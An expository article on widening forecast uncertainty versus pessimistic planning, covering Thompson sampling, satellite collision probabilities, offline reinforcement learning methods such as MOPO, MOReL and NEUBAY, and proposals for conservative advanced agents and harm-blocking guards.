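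Multiplying the variance of the beliefs by about *d*, and so the standard deviation by about √*d*, prevents this lock-in. The agent's regret, the reward it loses by not always taking the best option, then grows at most in proportion to *d*^(3/2)√*T* over *T* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the widening, optimistic draws become rarer as *d* grows. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting each observation as 1/*d* of an observation produces the same widening.

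Full inflation is often unnecessary. Hamidi and Bayati show that much less is enough if the best option varies from round to round independently of the agent's errors, and if no direction is much more uncertain than the rest. In a simulation with 50 weights and 100 new random options in each round, full inflation did worse than none. A version that used modest inflation and switched to the full amount only when some directions were much more uncertain than others performed about as well as the uninflated version.

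The extra trials are usually harmless when the options are advertisements, but a delivery robot that samples from very wide beliefs will sometimes cross dangerous ice because an optimistic sample made the ice look safe.

### Satellites that seem safer when tracking is worse

The main counterexample to widening comes from satellite collision warnings. When two objects are due to pass close to each other, the operator estimates how far apart they will be and computes the chance of a collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains why, beyond a certain point, greater uncertainty about the objects' positions lowers the computed chance.

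Let *D* be the estimated miss distance, *R* the combined radius of the two objects, and *S* the standard deviation of the error in each direction across their path. If *S* is much larger than *R*, the computed chance is approximately

[*R*²/(2*S*²)] × e^(−*D*²/(2*S*²))

As *S* grows, the exponential factor rises because a direct hit becomes more consistent with the estimate. But the fraction in front falls because the total probability is spread over a larger area, so less of it lands on a target of fixed size. The chance of a hit peaks at *S* = *D*/√2.

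Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimated miss distance is 100 metres. A NASA group that Balch and colleagues describe treats a computed chance above 0.044% as high risk:

| Position uncertainty (*S*) | Computed chance of collision | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.0007% | No |
| 50 m | 0.068% | Yes |
| 71 m | 0.092% | Yes |
| 100 m | 0.076% | Yes |
| 200 m | 0.028% | No |
| 500 m | 0.005% | No |

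Correcting an operator's estimate of the uncertainty from 25 metres to 50 triggers a warning, but correcting it from 100 metres to 200 cancels one.

When the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the operator will always be at least 99.5% sure that they won't collide, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Balch and colleagues calculate that an operator using the NASA threshold would identify 91% of real head-on collisions at that uncertainty, 65% at twenty times the radius, and none above about 34 times. For a combined radius of 5 metres, 34 times is about 170 metres, and operators usually face uncertainties of hundreds of metres.

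Balch and colleagues conclude that probability is unsuited to this kind of uncertainty. They prove that any method that produces an ordinary continuous distribution will give high confidence to some false statements, however good the data. To show this, they choose a region around the true value so small that it gets almost no probability. Nearly all the probability then goes to the false statement that the true value lies outside that region.

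A Bayesian can reply that the small probabilities may be calibrated. Very few poorly tracked encounters end in a collision, so 0.005% could be the right frequency. On this view the fault is in the decision rule, under which poor tracking counts as evidence of safety. Either way, an operator who widens the forecast and keeps the same threshold will miss more collisions.

Balch and colleagues recommend a different rule. The operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position that is very likely to contain the true position, and moves a satellite if the regions come closer than the satellites' combined radius. Wider uncertainty always makes the operator more cautious under this rule. With regions that extend four standard deviations, the operator misses at most 0.23% of impending collisions, if the errors follow a bell curve and their standard deviations are correct. If the real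 standard deviations are twice as large, the guaranteed limit rises to 52%, so the rule depends on forecasts that are wide enough.

Widening the predicted distribution causes more false alarms, which operators can reduce by tracking the objects again before they decide. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) proposes basing decisions on the range of plausible miss distances.

### When to widen

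Widening the predicted distribution makes an agent safer when the mean outcome is acceptable but outcomes past some threshold are bad, such as a parcel arriving late or a robot overrunning the kerb. Each increase in width then raises the computed risk, so the agent leaves a larger margin. Widening also makes a risk-averse investor stake less. These benefits depend on widening the right forecasts. When the forecasts for both routes were widened by the same factor, the delivery robot still took the icy one.

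Widening the predicted distribution without moving its average doesn't change the choices of a planner that compares only averages. It also has no effect if the planner subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted standard deviation and the designer then tunes the penalty's size for the best results. Doubling every standard deviation would halve the best penalty per unit of standard deviation.

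Widening the predicted distribution makes plans more reckless when the danger is small compared with the area of uncertainty around it, as with another satellite or an open manhole. It can also encourage gambling if the payoff is convex, or if the agent will miss its target unless something unusual happens. Even where widening makes an agent more cautious, too much of it hurts performance, as when the noisiest version of the *Doom* model produced a weaker player than a slightly less noisy one.

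A designer can check for these problems by running the planner with its standard deviations multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, both for all actions and for only the least familiar ones. If wider forecasts make the planner choose a riskier plan, the designer needs to change the decision rule before changing the forecasts.

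## Trials of pessimistic planning

A wider forecast makes an agent safer only if its decision rule leads it to act more cautiously when it is uncertain. A pessimistic planner does this: it scores each plan using a low estimate of its value, either by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty or by assuming the worst plausible model. Most trials have been in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't test actions during training, so it won't discover its model's mistakes until it is deployed.

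### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward *r* for each action with

*r* − *λu*

where *u* is a limit on the model's error for that action in that state, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The planner then maximises the total penalised reward in the model.

To see why this is safe, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is *γ*, so no policy has a value above 1/(1 − *γ*). Let *u* be the largest possible gap between the model's probability and the true probability of any event at the next step. An error of this size can change the average value of the next state by at most *u*/(1 − *γ*), or *γu*/(1 − *γ*) after discounting. If *λ* is *γ*/(1 − *γ*), the penalty covers the largest possible error at every step, so a policy's penalised score never exceeds its real value.

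Let *J*(*π*) be the real value of policy *π*, *S*(*π*) its penalised score, and *E*(*π*) the discounted total of *u* that it meets in the model. The score is also never more than 2*λE*(*π*) below the real value, because the model can undervalue a policy by at most *λE*(*π*) and the penalty takes off the same amount again. The planner chooses the policy *π*\* with the highest score, so for every other policy *π*,

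*J*(*π*\*) ≥ *S*(*π*\*) ≥ *S*(*π*) ≥ *J*(*π*) − 2*λE*(*π*)

The chosen policy is therefore almost as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. Such policies usually include the one that collected the data.

The penalty in the proof is severe. With a discount factor of 0.99, *λ* is 99, so a possible error of 1% cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Nobody can calculate the true *u* either, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted, and tuned *λ*.

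"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" tests a penalty for uncertainty on 12 datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The penalty raised the score on 11 of the 12 datasets, and the average rose from about 24 to 37. On the other dataset, a mixture of good and mediocre data from a one-legged hopper, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. In another test, the agent had to make a simulated cheetah jump using data that showed it running. The best recorded run was worth 1,809 under the new reward. The agent reached 2,971 without the penalty and 4,017 with it, so a penalised agent can still go beyond its data.

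These scores are low by current standards. By 2026, the best pessimistic methods averaged about 84 on a newer version of the same 12 datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied this kind of penalty to real robots.

### Ending the imagined trajectory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) presented a stricter method at the same time. The method divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. An imagined trajectory that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward at every step. In practice, a pair counts as unknown if the next-state predictions of any two of four networks differ by more than a threshold.

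How much this costs depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. If rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, and the best policy first does so at step *T*, the loss from halting is at most

[2*R*/(1 − *γ*)] × E[*γ*^*T*]

With *R* = 1 and *γ* = 0.99, this limit is 181 if *T* is 10, which is most of the possible range of 200. If *T* is 500, it is only 1.3.

In tests on four simulated robots, a planner without the HALT state did about as well as earlier methods at first. After a few hundred rounds of improvement, its real performance fell sharply on three of the four, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to model exploitation. With the HALT state, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted value was never far above the real one. On the 12 datasets that Yu and colleagues used, the planner with the HALT state averaged a score of 64, although the softer penalty did better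 on all four cheetah datasets.

Training data still limited the results. A simulated four-legged robot scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random actions.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cuts trajectories off when they enter unfamiliar territory, but gives a reward of zero from then on. This is pessimistic only if ordinary rewards are positive. A delivery robot charged ten cents for every minute on the road would head for unfamiliar territory, because the charges would stop there.

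### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose a dataset covers 100 options. One of them succeeds 60% of the time and appears 1,000 times. The other 99 succeed 50% of the time and appear four times each. The chance that at least one of the 99 succeeds all four times is 99.8%, so an agent that picks the option with the highest average will almost always pick a worse one. This is the optimizer's curse, made worse by uneven data, and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls it spurious correlation.

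The proposed remedy is to score each option by its estimated value minus a margin of error. A standard formula gives margins of 0.06 for the familiar option and 1.02 for each of the others, and these hold for all 100 options at once with 95% probability. The familiar option then scores about 0.54 and an unfamiliar option with a perfect record scores −0.02, so the agent correctly chooses the familiar option.

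The proof is short. Let *q* be an option's true value, *q̂* its estimate and *U* its margin, and suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. If the agent picks option *c* and the best option is *b*, then

*q*(*c*) ≥ *q̂*(*c*) − *U*(*c*) ≥ *q̂*(*b*) − *U*(*b*) ≥ *q*(*b*) − 2*U*(*b*)

The agent loses at most twice the margin of the best option. Knowing little about the bad options doesn't weaken this bound, because ignorance only lowers their scores. For decisions over many steps, *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same bound with the discounted margins summed along the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues also prove that in a standard class of problems, no other method can have a much better worst case.

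The result holds only if the margins are wide enough. If the agent made them all ten times too small, an option with a perfect record would score 0.90 and the familiar option 0.59, so the agent would again pick lucky options.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes tighter margins that shrink when outcomes vary little. But an option that succeeds four times out of four has a sample variance of zero, so a margin based only on that variance would vanish even if the option was just lucky. To prevent this, formulas of this type usually include an extra term that depends only on the number of observations.

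### Planning for the worst model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single world model with a set of plausible ones. The planner looks for the policy *π* whose value is highest under the worst model *m* in the set *M*:

max over *π* of [min over *m* in *M* of *J*(*π*, *m*)]

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes most pessimistic methods as versions of this problem that differ in which set they use and how strictly they apply the worst case.

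The problem is much easier to solve if the worst case can be different at every state and action. The planner can then work backwards from the end, valuing each state *s* at

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of {*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × min over *p* of E*ₚ*[*V*(*s*′)]}

where *p* ranges over the plausible distributions of the next state *s*′.

This assumption would have helped the delivery robot, which wrongly treated its errors on the sixteen icy blocks as independent. A worst-case planner that allows an extra half minute on every block adds 8 minutes to the 24-minute average and gets 32. If the dry route can take at most 31 minutes, the planner chooses it, even without an estimate of how the errors are correlated.

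The same calculation is far too cautious when errors are independent. The total then has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so an allowance of 8 minutes covers errors of up to four standard deviations.

### Where the penalty vanishes

The proofs assume that the penalty, margin or set of models covers the true error. In practice, each usually comes from the agent's own model, so it is smallest where the agent is wrongly confident. Robust control has the same weakness, which is why the delivery robot took the icy route even when it planned for the worst case.

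Yu and colleagues recommend raising *λ* if their estimate of the error is too low. This can compensate for a model that understates all its errors by the same factor, but not for one that misses an error entirely. In Young's hidden-coin experiment, a penalty based on the networks' disagreement would have shrunk by a factor of 660 during training, although the epistemic uncertainty hadn't changed.

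Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several penalties tracked the real errors of learned models. They first tested the penalties on data that other policies had collected. Then they trained policies without a penalty, picked the five whose value the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined trajectories in the true simulator. The second test shows whether a penalty would detect model exploitation as it happens.

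The best penalty was the spread of the ensemble's predictions. Its rank correlation with the true error fell from 0.82 in the first test to 0.61 in the second on the simulated cheetah, but was 0.79 in both tests on the hopper. So exploitation weakens the signal in some tasks but doesn't eliminate it. Lu and colleagues also found that good penalties can be very small far from the data, sometimes correctly, since a model may generalise well. A high rank correlation shows only that a penalty tends to be larger where errors are larger, not that it is large enough.

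### A different explanation for the early results

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether penalties work by compensating for the model's errors, in which case a perfect model should need none. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The penalties dropped to zero, as intended, but the agents failed completely on most tasks.

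The cause was that the imagined trajectories were short. In these methods, the agent starts from a recorded state and imagines only a few steps, to stop errors from building up. It estimates the value of each state from the reward plus its estimate for the next state. Some states are just far enough from the data that a trajectory can reach them only on its last step. The agent uses its estimates for these states to value others, but it never imagines acting from these states, so it never corrects the estimates.

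Suppose the robot always simulates five blocks ahead, and a certain alley is exactly five blocks from the nearest recorded street. If the robot's untrained estimate of the alley's value is far too high, nothing will correct it. The planner favors such places because it looks for the highest value, and the overestimate spreads from the alley to every street that leads there.

Sims and colleagues found that the estimated values grew exponentially during training. Justifying them would have required rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. In a small test environment, correcting the value estimates only at these edge states fixed the problem. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had worked mainly by keeping agents away from such states. Their own method applies pessimism to the value estimates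 instead of the model, and it still works when the model is perfect.

This weakens the older benchmark results as evidence about overprecision, because a penalty may raise an agent's score by correcting a fault in how the agent learns values rather than a forecast that is too narrow.

### Measuring the data instead of the model's confidence

An agent can also judge a plan by how much data supports it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, do this for world models that generate video of what will follow from an action. Their method, CURE, compares the planner's choices with always taking some fixed action *b*. It trusts the model only if, for every *b*, the following quantity is above a small negative tolerance:

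(predicted gain over *b*) − *ε* × *D*

Here *ε* is the model's error on recorded cases it didn't train on, and *D* is large when the planner or *b* relies on actions that are rare in the data. If the planner always takes an action with a share *p*₁ of the data, and *b* has a share *p*₂, then *D* = √(1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂). If *ε* is 0.05, the predicted gain must exceed about 0.12 to outweigh the second term when the shares are 25% and 75%, and about 0.71 when they are 0.5% and 99.5%. The calculation doesn't use the model's confidence in its own video.

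If the test fails, CURE collects new data where coverage is thin. If it passes, CURE may retrain the model to give more weight to rare actions, or generate more videos for each action before choosing. Kim and colleagues compared it with pessimistic rules on four tasks, including kicking a ball in a gust of wind and pushing blocks on a table. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1. The columns give the share of the data that departs from a default action:

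| Method | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from data counts | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| Average minus a multiple of the spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, same number of videos per action | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| CURE, full version | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE's regret was 10% to 25% below that of the best pessimistic rule. But at the two higher levels of coverage, the full version of CURE generated 16 videos per action, while the other methods generated four. When every method generated four, CURE's regret was lower by about 10%, 19% and 5% at the three levels of coverage.

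Coverage alone doesn't explain the gain, because the rule that relied on data counts did worst of the three pessimistic rules. CURE also changes how the model trains and which data it gets, and its clearest advantage was in choosing what to collect. In the simulated block-pushing task with the thinnest coverage, 300 new recordings cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29 when CURE chose them, to 0.31 when they were spread evenly over all actions, and to 0.38 when they were collected where the model was most uncertain.

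### Using the model only where it is reliable

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) let the agent keep collecting real data but restrict where it may use its model. An imagined trajectory ends if the networks disagree too much at any one step, or if small disagreements add up to too much over many steps. This stops the agent from learning from predictions that are probably wrong, without having to penalize it as the HALT state does.

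Within the trusted region, the method removes the networks' disagreement from the forecast and tracks it separately, to keep the forecast from being too wide. In a simple random walk, ordinary ensemble trajectories spread out much more than the real system did, because the disagreement added to the real noise at every step.

With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller. A related system learned a filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest safe one and treats uncertain regions as failures. It had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the average number of failures, but it does not strictly guarantee safety. The approach assumes that the networks are right on average wherever they agree, so it cannot guard against a mistake they all share. Frauenknecht and colleagues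 add that researchers still know little about measuring uncertainty in models that plan from camera images.

An agent that avoids everything uncertain will never learn about it. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore subtracts uncertainty from a plan's score when the agent practises in its model and adds it when the agent acts in the real environment. Agents built this way needed roughly half as much real data. Rewarding uncertainty suits a simulated robot, but it would encourage a real one to take physical risks, such as walking on ice.

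### The case against pessimism

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism wastes opportunities when an agent can learn as it acts. Their example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The data contain only the first machine, which pays off half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so an agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement never tries it.

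An alternative to pessimistic planning is to maximise the average value over all plausible models and let the policy depend on what happens along the way. Suppose such an agent tries the unknown machine ten times before deciding. If that machine pays off 10% of the time, the agent averages four fewer wins than if it had never tried it. If the machine pays off 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent averages 40 more. The advantage comes from being able to switch back, which an agent can't do after an irreversible step.

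NEUBAY, their algorithm, applies this to robots. It trains 100 networks and uses one, picked at random, throughout each imagined trajectory. It doesn't penalize uncertainty, but it uses uncertainty to decide when to stop. A trajectory ends when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The agent then uses its estimate of the remaining value instead of assuming the worst.

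The trajectories often run for 64 to 512 steps, while older methods stopped after a few steps. Longer trajectories reduce the edge-of-reach problem because the agent discounts its doubtful estimate of the final state more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate is weighted at 95% after five steps and 8% after 256. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off so that trajectories ended sooner, the average score on the 12 main datasets fell from 80 to 23.

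They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the best average score on seven, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. Its averages were below those of the best pessimistic method that plans with a model:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
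| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The averages don't show how NEUBAY's results varied by type of dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but fairly broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. On the 12 main datasets, small penalties left the average unchanged, and the largest lowered it from 80 to 57. One hopper dataset improved from 54 to 106 with a penalty, but in the mazes even a small one nearly always led to failure. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing agents in the true environment, as is common in this field. A designer who can't run such tests would have to choose the settings, or the size of a penalty, some other way.

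Pessimism is better when the data contain good behaviour but cover little else, or when one mistake could be permanent. Averaging over models is better when the recorded behaviour is poor, the coverage is reasonable and the agent can recover from a bad trial. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical. If a designer can collect more data, filling the gaps in coverage may help more than either method.

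NEUBAY also needs its ensemble to represent its uncertainty accurately. If all 100 networks wrongly agreed that the second slot machine paid off 40% of the time, the agent would never try it and so never correct the error, whereas a few plays would reveal that a shared estimate of 90% was wrong.

### Proposals for advanced agents

Some researchers want to use pessimism to prevent catastrophes that nobody has thought to forbid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a probability to every world model in a very large class. The agent adds models to a set, most probable first, until their total probability passes a threshold *β*, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, a 95% threshold leaves out the last one and a 99.5% threshold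 includes it. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person, when its own pessimistic prospects look worse than the mentor's.

Cohen and Hutter prove that with a high enough threshold, the agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The class contains models that match all past experience but predict the lowest possible reward forever after such an event. The data can't rule these models out because the event hasn't occurred, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps them in its set and avoids the event. Over time, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

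The guarantee requires the true model to be in the class and the agent to calculate every probability correctly, which no real computer could do for a class this large. An approximation that discards improbable models could discard the ones that provide the protection. The theorem also protects only against new kinds of event, so it does not stop the agent from repeating a harmful act that the mentor has already committed.

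Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guard that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. Let *wᵢ* be the probability of hypothesis *i* given the data, and *hᵢ* the chance of harm under it. If the true hypothesis has probability *w*\* and chance of harm *h*\*, then *w*\**h*\* can't exceed the largest *wᵢhᵢ*, so

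*h*\* ≤ (largest *wᵢhᵢ*)/*w*\*

The guard doesn't know *w*\*, but it can put a floor under it. If the true hypothesis had probability *p* before any data arrived, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its probability never falls below *δp*. This follows because the average of 1/*w*\* can't rise as data from the true hypothesis come in, which limits the chance that it ever becomes very large. The guard can therefore use

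*h*\* ≤ (largest *wᵢhᵢ*)/(*δp*)

The bound can be extremely cautious. If *p* is 0.001 and *δ* is 1%, the guard divides by 0.00001, so it can certify that the chance of harm is below 1% only if every *wᵢhᵢ* is below 1 in 10 million. A single hypothesis with a probability of 1% could block an action by giving it more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. The bound becomes more practical once enough independent data has made the true hypothesis the most probable one. The guard can then use the *hᵢ* of the hypothesis with the largest *wᵢhᵢ*, with no division.

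Like Cohen and Hutter's, this proposal depends on the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. If it isn't, *p* is zero and the bound is uninformative. If an overprecise learner wrongly pushes the probability of a dangerous hypothesis towards zero, *wᵢhᵢ* also becomes tiny and the guard would allow the action. Someone also has to define harm, choose a value for *p* and find the worst hypothesis among an enormous number.

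### The robot that stops moving

Too much caution can leave an agent with no acceptable plan. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that have to cross a crowd. A typical planner forecasts each pedestrian's path separately and avoids everywhere they might go. Suppose the forecast's standard deviation grows by half a metre per second. After four seconds, a region extending two standard deviations either side of one pedestrian is 8 metres wide, enough to block a corridor. The planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

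As a remedy, some designers narrowed the forecasts by limiting how far the predicted variance could grow. Trautman and Krause argue that the underlying problem is the planner's assumption that pedestrians won't react to the robot. In a dense crowd, a robot with perfect forecasts of where everyone would walk if it weren't there could still find no gap. People get through because others make room for them.

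One model forecasts the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together and gives low probability to combinations in which they come too close. On recordings of people entering and leaving a building, it chose paths about as good as those of the real pedestrians or better. A planner that only reduced the variance of separate forecasts was still far too cautious in one of the tests. The pedestrians in a recording can't respond to a robot, so these tests don't show how people would behave around a real one.

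A stationary robot isn't always safe either, for example when it stops halfway across a road. But relying on people to make room creates a new way to underestimate variance. If the model overestimates the chance that a pedestrian will step aside, the robot will keep walking towards someone who is looking at a phone.
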